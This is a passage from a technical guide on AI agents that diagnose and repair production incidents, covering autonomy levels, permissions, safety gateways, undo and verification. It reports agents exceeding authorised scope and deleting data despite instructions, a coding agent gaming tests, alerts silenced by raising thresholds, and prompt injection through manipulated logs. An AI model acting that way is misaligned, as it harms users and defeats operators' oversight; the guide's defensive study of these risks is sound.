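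The last paragraph follows AWS's design for the plans its agent proposes, which include steps to resolve the incident, confirm that the fix worked, and reverse it. Even a good summary helps only if the engineer still knows the system well enough to question the summary.

### Anthropic's agent for build and test failures

Anthropic's agent for its build and test system mostly investigates and proposes, so it works largely at L1. It has its own service account and receives reports of incidents from alerts, engineers in the team's chat channel, and an internal page open to anyone in the company. One agent coordinates several others, which check the monitoring data, logs, code changes and earlier incidents in parallel, then combines their findings into a report. Written instructions guide the search. The instructions for one class of bug are 617 lines long and record every step that Sachin Malhotra,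 the engineer who built the system, takes in a typical investigation.

The agent's first analysis appears a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. In the fastest cases, it names the cause within four minutes. Malhotra concedes that the agent isn't always right the first time, but gives no error rate. An analysis at 14 minutes would come too late to meet a 99.99% uptime target during a total outage, though it may still arrive before an engineer working alone would have found the cause.

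Most often, the agent's fix is a proposed code change, which the on-call engineer reviews, merges and deploys. If the system needs a drain or more capacity, the agent tells the team and a person makes the change. At ten one evening, a colleague told Malhotra that about 44 tests were not running. The agent found that they had disappeared that morning when someone turned on a feature flag, a switch for a piece of new code, and judged that it would be safe to turn the flag off. Malhotra asked the colleague to turn it off, and three minutes later the agent confirmed that errors had returned to normal.

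The break-even rule helps explain why this arrangement suits a build system. A broken test pipeline holds up Anthropic's engineers but doesn't necessarily interrupt the service for customers, so waiting a few minutes for review does relatively little harm. The reviewer can also see exactly what will happen by reading the proposed code change. AWS describes a similar arrangement in which Kiro writes the fix, a developer approves it, and the change then deploys automatically. That developer is approving a production change and should review it as one.

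A separate agent in Anthropic's setup acts with more freedom. It releases new code gradually, sending it a small share of traffic, watching for problems, and turning the feature flag up or down by itself. These steps are small and easy to reverse, so they are good candidates for L3. However, the agent runs with Malhotra's own permissions. Kiro also ran with an engineer's permissions before the AWS outage of December 2025, and Google forbids its agents from using an engineer's standing credentials.

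The agent also writes daily and weekly summaries, including a report every Monday for the engineer who takes over. It adds the cause, the fix and the lesson of each incident to a file that it reads before the next investigation. One entry records a mistake by Malhotra, who had drawn a conclusion from a configuration file before checking the metrics.

### The Kiro team's triage agent

The team that runs the servers behind Kiro investigates its own alerts with Kiro's command-line version. Somarouthu (2026), in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, reports that 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read data, so requiring approval for every write would interrupt only about one call in 32. In an agent with broader access, a single call among the other 3.1% could be a deletion. This agent has read-only access to AWS accounts, so it could not delete an environment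 there.

In Somarouthu's main example, an alarm fired at 2:33 on a Sunday morning because a model's responses were stalling partway through. The agent posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later. It had narrowed the cause to either a bug in production or a problem with scaling capacity, and it recommended a next step. The on-call engineer read the report, decided what to do and replied in one sentence. The agent carries out about 250 investigations a month, with a median time of 13.6 minutes. These figures come from the team that makes the product.

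The agent can also run checks that an engineer would be unlikely to attempt in the middle of the night. A week earlier, another alarm had looked like a capacity shortage affecting an entire model. The agent matched each error to the record of where the request had gone and found that 96.5% of the errors came from just two of the isolated groups of servers, so adding capacity everywhere would have been the wrong repair.

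When a decision is ambiguous, the system asks models from three providers and gathers more evidence if they disagree. Disagreement is a better trigger than one model's stated confidence because the operator can observe it from outside. Agreement is weaker evidence, since all three models see evidence from the same investigation and may misread it in the same way. The agent must also rule out rival explanations before it names a cause, which guards against the confident half-answers that Somarouthu warns about.

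The team gives the agent different levels of autonomy for different actions. The agent may investigate freely and post its findings, but it never resolves a ticket or changes a ticket's severity, so it cannot close an incident that is still hurting users or make one look minor. It increasingly drafts code fixes and new alarm thresholds, and a person must review each of them. The thresholds need particular care because a badly chosen one could keep the next alarm from firing.

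Somarouthu describes the on-call engineer's new job as working through a queue of decisions on investigations the agent has finished. At 250 investigations a month, about eight arrive each day, at any hour, and an engineer who finds the first seven correct may not read the eighth closely.

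## Limiting the agent's access and checking each action before it runs

An agent whose credentials allow it to delete a database can do so even if the operator has graded deletion as "never". Each grade therefore has to be enforced by permissions and checks that hold whatever the agent decides. Most of these belong in ordinary software outside the model.

### An account of its own

Letting an agent use its developer's credentials is the quickest way to get it working, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues call this a severe reliability risk because a single bad prompt could then bring down Google's serving systems worldwide. Engineers tend to accumulate permissions from job to job, and a repair agent needs few of them. Kiro, for example, inherited an overly broad role before the AWS outage of December 2025.

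Google gives each agent its own identity, which software can distinguish from a person's. Systems can then block agents from taking actions reserved for people. The separate identity also shows who made each change. If an agent shares an engineer's account, a colleague who joins the incident can't tell whether the agent or the engineer restarted the service.

Between incidents, the agent's account should have almost no permissions. Google grants access on demand. In the shop's case, the agent might get permission to roll back the payment service, and nothing else, for 15 minutes. An agent that needs this 20 times a month holds the permission for five hours out of 720. For the rest of the month, neither the agent nor a thief with its credentials can roll anything back. However, short-lived permissions offer little protection against a wrong repair during an incident, because the agent holds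 them then. They also have to be issued by other software, because an agent that can grant itself permissions effectively has them all.

Read access needs limits too, because a "read-only" agent that can open files containing passwords can do whatever those passwords allow. PocketOS's agent found its token in a file unrelated to its task. Operators should keep credentials where the agent's account can't read them.

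The agent should also be unable to delete or overwrite backups, since ending an outage almost never requires it. Even without that permission, it could destroy backups that are deleted along with the original data, as PocketOS's were. At least one copy should therefore be in a separate account that no production credential can change.

### A closed list of actions

The operator must also decide what form the agent's requests can take. The least restrictive tool is a shell, a command line that accepts any command. Meesala (2026), in *7 Essential Guardrails for Building AI SRE Agents*, argues that with a shell, safety depends on the model choosing correctly every time. He built an agent of this kind, tested it on simulated services with injected failures, and saw it be confidently wrong. He recommends narrow tools that each do one thing, such as one that lists a named service's recent releases.

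Each tool that changes something also needs limits on its settings. Meesala gives the example of a short script that accepts a cache lifetime of 60 to 3,600 seconds, 5 to 100 database connections, and one to four retries, and rejects every other setting. If the agent proposes 500 connections, the script blocks the change, however persuasive the agent's explanation.

These limits can be stricter for the agent than for people. In Meesala's sample incident, a person deploys a release that cuts the cache lifetime from 300 seconds to 5 and overloads the database. The script would stop an agent from proposing that value.

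Many operators connect agents to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets a model discover and call tools. Meesala warns that MCP is not a security boundary by itself, so the server behind each tool must hold the credentials and reject bad requests.

A closed list will sometimes block a good repair, as Takayama found when AWS's agent could not restore a missing firewall rule. Operators can look for actions to add in the log of rejected requests. If the agent keeps proposing a safe repair that engineers then make by hand, that repair probably belongs on the list.

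### Separating reasoning from execution

AOI, the research system that Yang and colleagues tested on AIOpsLab, splits the agent into parts with different permissions. The Observer forms theories about the fault and decides what to do next, but it can't run commands. It sends instructions to the Probe, which can only read from the system, or to the Executor, which can change it. Before acting, the Executor can have the Probe check the system again. A filter compares each of the Executor's commands with 47 permitted patterns. A fourth part, the Compressor, shortens the raw output for the Observer.

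When both systems used the small model Qwen3-14B, AOI solved an average of 38.6% of AIOpsLab's tasks per run and Stratus solved 22.1%. AOI's 66.3% was a best-of-five score. On the 13 tasks that required a repair, AOI succeeded at three in every run and Stratus at an average of two. In one run each with GPT-4o-mini, AOI completed seven repairs and Stratus completed three. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed ten in the benchmark's basic agent, which lacks AOI's separation.

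Yang and colleagues say that Stratus sometimes attempted repairs too early and corrupted the system, and that AOI prevents this by separating reasoning from execution. The scores are consistent with that explanation but don't establish it, because AOI also handles memory and evidence differently. Yang and colleagues did not report how many harmful actions either system took. Their results do suggest that an operator can separate reasoning from execution without making the agent less successful.

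A command's form may not show whether it is safe to run, as one of the paper's examples also illustrates. A hotel-booking application had lost a storage definition that its databases needed. AOI recreated the definition, deleted the databases' pending claims for storage, and restarted every service, and the application recovered. Deleting the claims was harmless because no data was attached to them yet. If the databases had been working, the same kind of command could have destroyed their data, depending on how the operator had set up the storage. To distinguish the two cases, a filter would have to check the state of each claim.

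*PocketAgents* (2026) describes a library of agents for defending against cyberattacks. Fixed code accepts an agent's report only if every target it names appeared in the telemetry that the agent retrieved during that session. This check catches an invented server name, but not a healthy server that the agent looked at and wrongly reports as a target.

The 2026 survey *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a cloud engineering system that combines identity, authorisation, limited permissions and isolation. Each run in the system's evaluation ended in either a verified deployment or a logged failure after a limited number of retries. An engineer can take over much more easily from a logged failure than from a half-finished change.

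### One drain request through Google's gateway

A *safety gateway* is software between the agent and production that checks each requested action against fixed rules and can block it. Google calls its gateway Actus, or the Actuation Agent, although its checks use fixed rules rather than a language model.

Suppose AI Operator wants to drain a location that it believes is failing. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe the following steps, though not the exact order of the checks:

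1. **Choosing a tool.** Actus gives AI Operator a filtered list of repair tools, and AI Operator chooses the drain. It can't run a script of its own.
2. **Making a plan.** Actus fills in the necessary settings and turns the request into a concrete plan. "Drain the failing location" might become an instruction to move all of one service's traffic out of one named location.
3. **Dry run.** A *dry run* is a rehearsal that reports what an action would change without changing it. Google requires every system that agents act on to support one, so that engineers and the gateway can see the likely blast radius in advance.
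4. **Open incident.** Actus confirms that the drain is for an incident that is still open. An agent acting on yesterday's alert would fail this check.
5. **Concurrent actions.** Actus looks for other changes under way that might conflict with the drain.
6. **Capacity.** Actus checks that there is enough capacity for the drain. It also enforces a limit on how many such actions can happen in a given time.
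7. **Risk.** Google assesses the risk from the current state of production, including deployments in progress, other incidents, the time of day, and how much of the service's permitted downtime is left. If the risk is high, Actus makes the downgrade to human approval described earlier.

Drains that engineers request through Google's AI command-line assistant must also pass a central safety check by Actus. This makes sense because a tired person can drain the wrong location too. Google doesn't publish Actus's thresholds or how many requests it refuses, so outsiders can't judge how many bad drains it stops or how many good ones it delays.

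A dry run shows the direct effects of a change, such as which machines will lose traffic. It may not show how other programs will react, for example by resending calls that fail during the change. Its result can also go out of date, as the DNS program's check did in AWS's outage of October 2025, so a gateway should repeat its quicker checks just before it acts.

### The capacity check on ten groups

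For the ten server groups described earlier, the capacity check could be a simple rule: the gateway allows a drain only if no remaining group would exceed 90% of its capacity. With n groups in service before the drain and the usual 800 requests a second, the condition is

800 / (100 × (n − 1)) ≤ 0.90

The first drain leaves nine groups at 88.9%, so the gateway allows it. The second would leave eight at 100%, so the gateway blocks it and sends the request to an engineer. The service keeps running, with the faulty group removed and the healthy group that set off the false alarm still in use.

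The limit has to be below 95%, the level at which the operator's rule drains a group. With a higher limit, a drain could pass the check and still push every remaining group over 95%.

If the second alarm had been real, refusing the drain would have left about one request in nine going to a faulty group until the engineer found another solution. That is serious, but much better than losing the whole service. At a peak of 880 requests a second, the gateway would refuse even the first drain, even though that drain was correct. The operator would have to add a healthy group before draining the faulty one, which would leave ten groups at 88%.

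The check depends on accurate traffic and capacity figures. Nine groups can take 810 requests a second before they pass the 90% limit, so a traffic increase of just over 1% would change the result. If the repair will take two hours, the gateway should use the highest traffic forecast for that period. It also needs an up-to-date capacity for each group. If one of the nine can handle only 80 requests a second, its equal share of 89 will overload it.

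The check can also fail when two requests arrive at the same moment. If two agents each ask to drain a different group, the gateway may count ten groups in service both times, calculate 88.9% twice, and allow both drains, which leaves eight groups at 100%. The gateway has to account for the first drain before it checks the second.

### Actions that pass every check and are still wrong

Suppose the false alarm comes first. The gateway lets the agent drain the healthy group because the other nine can carry the traffic. When another group then develops a real fault, the gateway blocks the agent from draining it because the wrong repair has used up the spare capacity. Customers keep getting errors until someone puts the healthy group back into service, even though every check has worked as designed.

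The online shop has a similar problem if its agent mistakes retries for rising demand and requests more payment servers. The tool is on the list, the incident is open, no other repair is under way, and the change adds capacity. The request therefore passes the gateway's checks, even though the repair leaves the faulty release in place.

These checks estimate whether an action will break something, but not whether it will fix the incident. Even the open-incident check only confirms that there is something to repair. Operators can partly address this by adding a condition to each repair, based on the same evidence that tells the agent when to call a person. For example, the gateway might allow extra payment servers only if the number of separate orders has risen. The gateway should collect this evidence itself, because the agent's summary may repeat the agent's mistake. Nobody will have written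 a suitable condition for unfamiliar faults, so the gateway should send those repairs to a person.

### Why written instructions are not enough

Writing "never delete a volume" in the agent's prompt only makes deletion less likely, though it takes much less work than building a gateway. The agents at PocketOS and Replit both had instructions that should have stopped them. If a model obeys an instruction in 99.9% of the cases where breaking it looks useful, and the cases are independent, the chance of at least one violation in 1,000 of them is 63%. An account without the necessary permission can't perform the forbidden action at all.

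Recent models sometimes exceed their authorised scope. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and most of the rest came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model were also involved in a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

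According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards for the test that led to the breach. OpenAI believes, based on its own later tests, that those safeguards would have prevented the incident. If it is right, operators should be wary of switching off protections even for a test.

Cybersecurity tests encourage models to find ways around barriers, so we can't tell from these cases how often a repair agent would exceed its authority. OpenAI says its newer GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. This should mean fewer violations, but an operator whose agent handles thousands of incidents still needs a gateway to catch the rest. Instructions are useful alongside the gateway because they reduce the number of bad requests and can give guidance that is hard to write as a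 fixed rule, such as "try the smallest repair first".

### Logs that outsiders can influence

The telemetry an agent reads can contain text from people outside the company. For example, web servers often record the address a visitor requested, even if no such page exists. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (Manivannan and Alharthi, 2026) points out that cloud providers record some user-supplied text word for word. Anyone who can use the service may therefore be able to get misleading text to the agent without breaking into anything, so operators should treat logs as untrusted input.

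*When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) tested whether manipulated telemetry could lead agents to choose a repair that weakens security. The tests used two agent designs, two models and AIOpsLab's three applications, with no real fault to repair. The agents chose the harmful repair in about 90% of 180 trials (96% with GPT-4o and 84% with the newer GPT-4.1). Both models are now old, and current ones may resist better, but an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once.

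Human approval is only a partial defence. The agents often added accurate system details to the false explanation, which would make it more convincing to an engineer. Commercial and research tools for detecting hidden instructions also did not reliably catch the manipulation.

Pasquini and colleagues' own defence, AIOpsShield, replaces text from outsiders with neutral labels before the agent reads it, so a username might become "User 12". During setup, it finds the parts of the telemetry that can contain such text. The same name always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that several errors involve one user. Engineers can still read the original logs.

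With AIOpsShield in place, none of the repeated attacks succeeded, and the agents did their normal work about as well as before. An operator can't use the 3/n rule to put an upper bound on the success rate of future attacks, because attackers look for whatever the test missed. The defence fails if the setup overlooks a place where outsiders can add text. A new release may create one, so the operator has to repeat the setup as the service changes. AIOpsShield also doesn't protect against attackers who can tamper with the agent's tools or other inputs.

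Removing user-supplied text may occasionally hide the cause of an incident. Pasquini and colleagues argue that such text contributes little to diagnosis, and their tests support this for AIOpsLab's faults. But Claude solved Anthropic's New Year's Eve incident by examining users' requests and noticing that the accounts shared an email template. A strict filter might have hidden both the requests and the template. In such cases the agent could hand the incident to an engineer, who can read the original text.

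Manivannan and Alharthi propose keeping user-supplied text but separating it from the fields that the cloud provider generates. Software would shorten the text, mark it clearly as data, and never use the raw text to link events. They consider these measures a precondition for production use, but their prototype doesn't yet implement most of them. Meesala also recommends marking log text as untrusted, but he considers limits on the agent's tools the stronger defence.

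The agents in Pasquini and colleagues' experiment had a general shell rather than a closed list of permitted actions. With such a list, an agent could not install software from an unapproved source, whatever it had read in the logs. Some harmful repairs look more ordinary, such as rolling a program back to an older version with a known security hole. To stop those, the rollback tool would have to reject any version the security team has not approved.

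## Stopping, undoing and verifying a repair under way

A wrong repair can still pass every check at the gateway, so the operator also needs ways to stop the agent, undo its changes, and detect when a repair hasn't worked.

### Keeping a wrong repair small

Papapanagiotou and colleagues require rate limits specific to agents, along with *circuit breakers*, which automatically halt an agent before it gets out of control. They publish no thresholds, so operators have to choose their own.

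In the ten-group example, a rate limit of one drain every 30 minutes would have given an engineer half an hour to notice the problem.

A limit on repair attempts within one incident should count every change to the service, even if the agent tries something different each time. A low limit can stop the agent before it finds a repair that works. In *STRATUS*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) report that the agent Stratus solved 9 of AIOpsLab's 13 repair problems when allowed nine retries per problem, but only two with a single attempt. This is the best argument against calling a person after the first failed repair. However, failed attempts in a test cluster don't harm users, and the agent ran on GPT-4o, which other models have long since surpassed. An operator could get some of the benefit by paging the engineer after the first failure and allowing one more small, reversible repair in the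 meantime, provided the agent has fully undone the first.

Circuit breakers can also work across incidents. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes two kinds in an agent system for a cloud provider's network. The first lowers the agent's autonomy level for one category of incident if the agent fails too often in that category. The second returns the whole system to only giving advice if failures rise across all categories.

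Suppose a breaker trips when three of the last ten repairs in a category have failed. An agent that normally fails 10% of the time has about a 7% chance of tripping it in any ten repairs through bad luck. If its failure rate rises to 50%, the chance is about 95%. Software outside the agent has to determine which repairs failed and count them. Otherwise, an agent that marks every repair as successful will never trip the breaker.

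Agents should also make one change at a time. If an agent restarts the payment service while rolling back checkout, and errors then rise, nobody can tell which change to reverse. Malik's system locks a network device before changing it. In Stratus, only one component can change the system at a time.

Where possible, the agent should apply a repair to a small part of the service first. If the shop runs 20 payment processes, the agent can change one and compare it with the other 19. If latency falls on all 20, something other than the repair caused the improvement. This doesn't work for repairs that affect everyone at once, such as a change to the service's network address, or for repairs that do harm only when repeated, as in the ten-group example, where the first drain was harmless.

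Google also wants every agent action to be highly interruptible, but stopping halfway can be worse than finishing. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the repair reduces a program to zero running copies, changes it, and then starts three copies. If someone stops the agent after the first step, the service stays off. Operators should therefore define a safe state for each multi-step repair and make the stop command return the system to it.

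### How long to wait before trying again

Suppose a restart takes 4 minutes and telemetry lags by 3. If the agent orders the restart at minute 0, the service is back at minute 4, and the first readings from it arrive at minute 7. An agent that checks every 2 minutes will see, at minute 2, the service as it was a minute before the restart began. At minutes 4 and 6, it will see a service that is still restarting. If it treats each reading as a failure, it will make three more changes before it has any evidence about the first, and if those changes are also restarts, the service may never come back.

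The shortest safe wait is

time for the repair to take effect + telemetry lag + averaging period

The wait here is 7 minutes for a direct reading, or 12 for a graph that averages the past five minutes. Three failed attempts with a 12-minute wait each use 36 of the 43.2 minutes of downtime that a 99.9% target allows in a month, which is another reason to keep the number of attempts low.

A fixed wait can still be too short during an outage, so software should also block the next attempt until every reading used in the check was taken after the repair took effect. If such readings don't arrive in time, the software should call a person.

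In one of Stratus's runs, an agent made this mistake while repairing the hotel-booking application that had lost a storage definition. It recreated the definition, looked at a database's storage claim, and found an error message that the definition did not exist. It concluded that the cluster's storage controller could not recognise the new definition. But the latest error was 14 seconds old, and the definition was only six seconds old when the agent checked it next, so the error predated the repair. The application was still down, so the repair may have been inadequate anyway, but this error was not evidence of that.

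The operator also needs a longer observation period before closing the incident. Malik calls this a "bake-in period", during which one of the system's agents watches for the fault to return. According to the shop's handover message, the agent restarted a payment process at 02:16, and latency had risen again by 02:31. A single check after 12 minutes could have missed the rise.

### Rewind, repair, replay

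The best-known design for undoing an operator's mistakes is much older than AI agents. Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, wanted to let human operators recover from their own errors, which earlier studies blamed for roughly 20% to 50% of outages. Restoring a backup removes the damage but also loses everything users have done since. Brown and Patterson built an email server that avoids this in three steps:

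1. **Rewind.** The system restores all stored data to a point before the damage.
2. **Repair.** The operator fixes the problem in any way that works.
3. **Replay.** The system carries out again what users did after that point, this time on the repaired server.

Replay is possible because a program between the users and the server records each request as an intention, such as "delete this message", rather than as a change to the disk. If an incoming message was lost the first time because the server was badly configured, the server can deliver it during replay.

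Replay can also contradict what users have already seen. For example, a corrected spam filter may remove a message that someone has read. The system detects such differences and puts an explanation in the user's mailbox. When it rejects mail, it delays the final notice to the sender, typically for four hours. If the operator fixes the server within that time, replay delivers the message. Once the final notice has gone out, the system won't deliver the message, because the sender may already have reacted to the rejection.

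In a test with 10,000 simulated users, rewinding took almost ten minutes, though the storage hardware could do a one-way restore in about eight seconds. Replay ran about 1.3 times as fast as requests arrived at peak, so half an hour of peak traffic would take about 23 minutes to replay. This is too slow to undo each of an agent's attempts, but acceptable for recovering from a disaster. Brown and Patterson had not yet tested the system with human operators. Their prototype also rewound the whole email service at once, while a modern shop spreads its data over many services.

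### How Stratus reverses its own repairs

Stratus reverses only its own changes and doesn't replay users' requests. Chen and colleagues call its rule *transactional no-regression*. A repair may stay in place only if the system is no worse afterwards, which Stratus judges by a severity score:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service targets + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive numbers. Before a repair, Stratus records the state of the system. It then runs up to 20 commands, logging each change and the previous state of whatever it changed. Afterwards, it calculates the severity again. If the severity is the same or lower, it keeps the repair. If the severity is higher or the system has crashed, a separate component called the Undo Agent reverses the changes, starting with the latest.

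Suppose the shop used this rule with weights of 1, 3 and 2. The agent first guesses that checkout waits too long for payment calls that have already failed, so it cuts the time limit from two seconds to one. More calls now time out, and the retries add load. The agent restores the old limit, then tries rolling back the payment release. With invented readings, the scores might be:

| Moment | Alerts | Broken targets | Unhealthy machines | Severity |
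|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first repair | 4 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| After cutting the time limit | 6 | 3 | 1 | 17, so undo |
| After the undo | 4 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| During the rollback | 5 | 3 | 3 | 20 |
| After the rollback | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1, so keep |

Chen and colleagues prove that severity never exceeds its starting level, but their proof covers only the scores between repairs, which here are 12, 12 and 1. Customers also experience the scores of 17 and 20 reached during repairs. The limit of 20 commands per repair restricts how much the agent can do, but a single slow command can still prolong the harm.

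The proof makes three explicit assumptions: only one agent changes the system at a time, undo restores the earlier state exactly, and each repair has a limited number of commands. Stratus can enforce the first assumption among its own components, but an engineer or another team's agent may still change the system during a repair. The second assumption fails if the shorter time limit has set off self-sustaining retries, because restoring the old setting won't stop them. An agent should therefore recheck the severity after an undo and call a person if it hasn't returned to its earlier level.

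The proof also assumes that the system does not change while the agent is only reading from it. In a real outage, the fault may keep spreading, so severity could rise during a good repair and Stratus would undo the repair. Under the same rule, Stratus can also keep a bad repair. With the shop's weights, a change that clears four alerts but breaks one more service target lowers the severity score by one, so Stratus would keep it.

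Chen and colleagues compared Stratus with other agents, all using GPT-4o:

| Agent | AIOpsLab, 13 repair problems | ITBench, 18 repair problems |
|---|---|---|
| Stratus | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| The benchmark's own agent | 46.2% | 9.2% |
| Flash | 38.5% | Not tested |
| ReAct | 23.1% | Not tested |
| Stratus with one attempt | 15.4% | 11.1% |
| Stratus with retries but no undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |

On AIOpsLab, Stratus solved one more problem with retries alone than with a single attempt, and another six when undo was added. Chen and colleagues explain that failed repairs left the system in a worse state, and later attempts could rarely recover it. The sample was small, at 13 problems, and a model that got the first repair right more often would need undo less. Stratus took an average of 13.5 minutes per problem, compared with under four minutes for the benchmark's own agent.

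Undo made no difference to Stratus's success rate on ITBench. Eight of its nine successes there came from simple restarts, so there was little damage to reverse. Chen and colleagues warn that without undo, side effects too small to trigger an alert could still accumulate.

### What undo cannot restore

An agent can't undo a deletion if no copy of the data exists. Stratus therefore refuses commands it can't reverse or replaces them with reversible ones, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues concede that perfect undo is still difficult for some application data and for effects outside the system.

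Messages are one such effect. If a wrong repair makes the shop tell 5,000 customers that their orders are cancelled, the shop can only send a correction. It could reduce this risk by holding non-urgent messages until the repair passes its checks, much as Brown and Patterson's server delays its final rejections.

Users also keep writing data during a repair. If the shop takes 60 orders a minute and an agent restores a ten-minute-old copy of the order database, 600 orders disappear from it. Replaying them could charge customers twice unless the payment service recognises repeated requests. Rolling back software can also make data inaccessible if the new version stored it in a format the old one can't read. Undoing a repair can't recover evidence that a restart erased from memory, so the agent has to save that evidence before restarting.

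An undo can also erase someone else's repair. Suppose an agent raises the number of payment servers from four to six, and an engineer then raises it to ten. If the agent undoes its change by restoring the recorded value, the shop is back to four servers. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes that each agent task carry an identifier into every system it touches. Software could then reverse only that task's changes, using stored versions where they exist and compensating actions elsewhere. Doing this across several kinds of system remains a research problem.

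An agent that makes a mistake should not be in charge of reversing it. Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, argues that whatever caused the mistake can also spoil the recovery. In the Gemini CLI case, a user asked the agent to move files into a new folder. The agent failed to create the folder but believed it had succeeded, and its move commands then destroyed the files one by one. When the user asked it to undo the move, the agent looked for the files in the folder that had never existed. Stratus's Undo Agent avoids this problem by mechanically reversing the recorded changes.

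### Checking that the repair worked

Before the user noticed the loss, Gemini CLI had checked its work. It listed the original folder, found it empty, and declared the step complete. An empty folder was what it would have found whether it had moved the files or destroyed them. A silenced alert can be just as ambiguous:

| What the agent did | Why the alert cleared | What reveals the problem |
|---|---|---|
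| Restarted the payment service | Memory is empty for now | Memory use that climbs again during the observation period |
| Drained a failing region that the others can't replace | The region has no requests left to fail | The success rate across all customers |
| Switched off the failing program | It no longer reports errors | A test purchase |
| Raised the alert's threshold | The rule no longer applies | A separate alarm that the agent can't edit |

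An agent can do any of these without intending to deceive anyone, especially if its instructions define success as a cleared alert. Google's AI Operator ends its work on an incident when the alert clears. This approach is safer if the alert measures what customers experience. Google's gateway also polls the infrastructure after an action to check whether the action succeeded.

Stratus requires three signs of recovery: the alert has cleared, the system's components are healthy, and user requests succeed. In one AIOpsLab problem, a service was running the wrong program file. Every component appeared healthy, but 115 of 117 test requests failed. Stratus kept working, found the wrong file and replaced it, and the next 120 requests succeeded.

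Test requests like these, which a program sends to imitate a customer, are called *synthetic requests*. They work even when few real customers are online or a drain has removed all the traffic. But even after 120 successes in a row, a failure rate of up to 2.5% is still plausible by the 3/n rule.

Synthetic requests also cover only what someone thought to test. Probably no test would have included the 22 images that crashed Anthropic's service on New Year's Eve. The success rate of real requests would reveal such a fault, provided the operator also watches the number of requests, because if customers have given up, the few remaining requests may all succeed.

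An agent may also learn to pass a predictable test without doing the task. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that made a data store six times faster and passed every correctness test. The store no longer kept the data and instead regenerated the values that the test always used. A repair agent could similarly restore only the product page that the synthetic customer visits. Operators can vary the test purchases and keep the test code where the agent can't read or change it. Review by a second agent helps less if that agent relies on the same incomplete information, as the paper notes.

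### A report of no critical incidents

Malik, who works in Microsoft's Azure networking group, makes the strongest claim that such controls work in production. Malik reports no critical incidents caused by autonomous agents in a cloud network that serves millions of customers. Without human help, the agents resolved more than 90% of incidents with well-understood causes, and resolution times fell from hours to minutes. They took unnecessary action in fewer than 5% of cases, with no visible effect on customers. Automatic rollbacks occurred in "a small percentage" of attempts, and all finished within their time limits.

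The text reports zero critical incidents but doesn't give the total number of incidents, so readers can't judge how strong this evidence is. Zero after 30,000 incidents would be much stronger evidence than zero after 300. The text also doesn't define a critical incident, and it describes the rollout as taking "multiple months" without giving dates. It attributes the result to the fact that no potentially harmful action reached production without appropriate verification, but an action that passed verification could still have caused harm.

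Malik compares the agents' times with a "human-driven baseline" but doesn't say whether people handled the same kinds of incident. If the agents took the easy cases and the baseline included hard ones, the agents would look faster even if they weren't. The text also gives no figures for conventional scripts, which might do equally well on well-understood faults.

The result may still be genuine. Before acting on a device, the system checks that other devices can carry its traffic, and large networks usually have spare routes, so an unnecessary repair may do no harm. But if this explains the result, it provides little evidence about agents that repair databases, where a wrong change can destroy the only current copy of the data.

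No outsider has checked the claim. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of research on cloud systems, found that every production report on such agents came from the operator that had built the agent, with no independent replication. One of those operators reported that its agent, DualLane, had 7.1% "agent-induced errors" after more than a year, compared with Malik's zero. Such errors don't necessarily harm customers, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

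## Diagnosing and repairing GPU and other hardware faults

Restarts and rollbacks repair software, but a broken GPU may need a technician to replace a part, and the operator has to do without it in the meantime. Companies that train AI models run clusters with tens of thousands of GPUs and deal with hardware faults every day. They automated much of the work of handling them without language models, so an agent has to improve on rules that already work fairly well.

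### Why one fault can stop thousands of GPUs

A cluster consists of *nodes*, servers that often hold eight GPUs each. During training, each GPU processes its own share of the data, then combines its results with those of the other GPUs before the next step begins. If one GPU stops, the others wait. In most training systems, every process then has to restart from the last *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the model, and repeat the work done since.

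Larger clusters fail more often and take longer to restart. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, estimate that a training job on 100,000 of Meta's GPUs fails every 18 minutes and takes up to 10 minutes to restart. That leaves 8 minutes of training in every 18, or 44%. They divide the job into groups of GPUs that each train a copy of the model, so only the group with the fault has to restart. With 98,000 GPUs, this cut the time lost to each failure to 3 minutes and raised the share of time spent training to 80%.

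According to Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), Meta's training run for Llama 3, a model released in 2024, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. With eight GPUs per server, that is 3.8 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. Meta's newer job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3, roughly 40% fewer. At the newer job's rate, 100,000 GPUs would have a failure about every 50 minutes, so the estimate of 18 minutes probably assumes less reliable hardware or counts more kinds of failure.

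### The main kinds of fault

| Fault | What happens | Share of interruptions in Meta's 32,000-GPU job |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory error | The hardware detects an error it can't correct, and the process using that memory stops | 22.9% |
| Lost or failing device | A GPU, disk or other device fails on its connection to the server | 18.0% |
| Numerical error or silent data corruption | The job produces wrong results, which may or may not stop it | 5.5% |
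| Network fault | A cable or switch fails | 5.3% |
| Slow node | The job continues at the pace of its slowest node | Not listed, because the job doesn't stop |

Memory errors have become more common with newer GPUs. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites a production study in which NVIDIA's H100 GPUs had uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as often as the older A100s. The H100s had 2.4 times as much memory, which may explain most of the increase.

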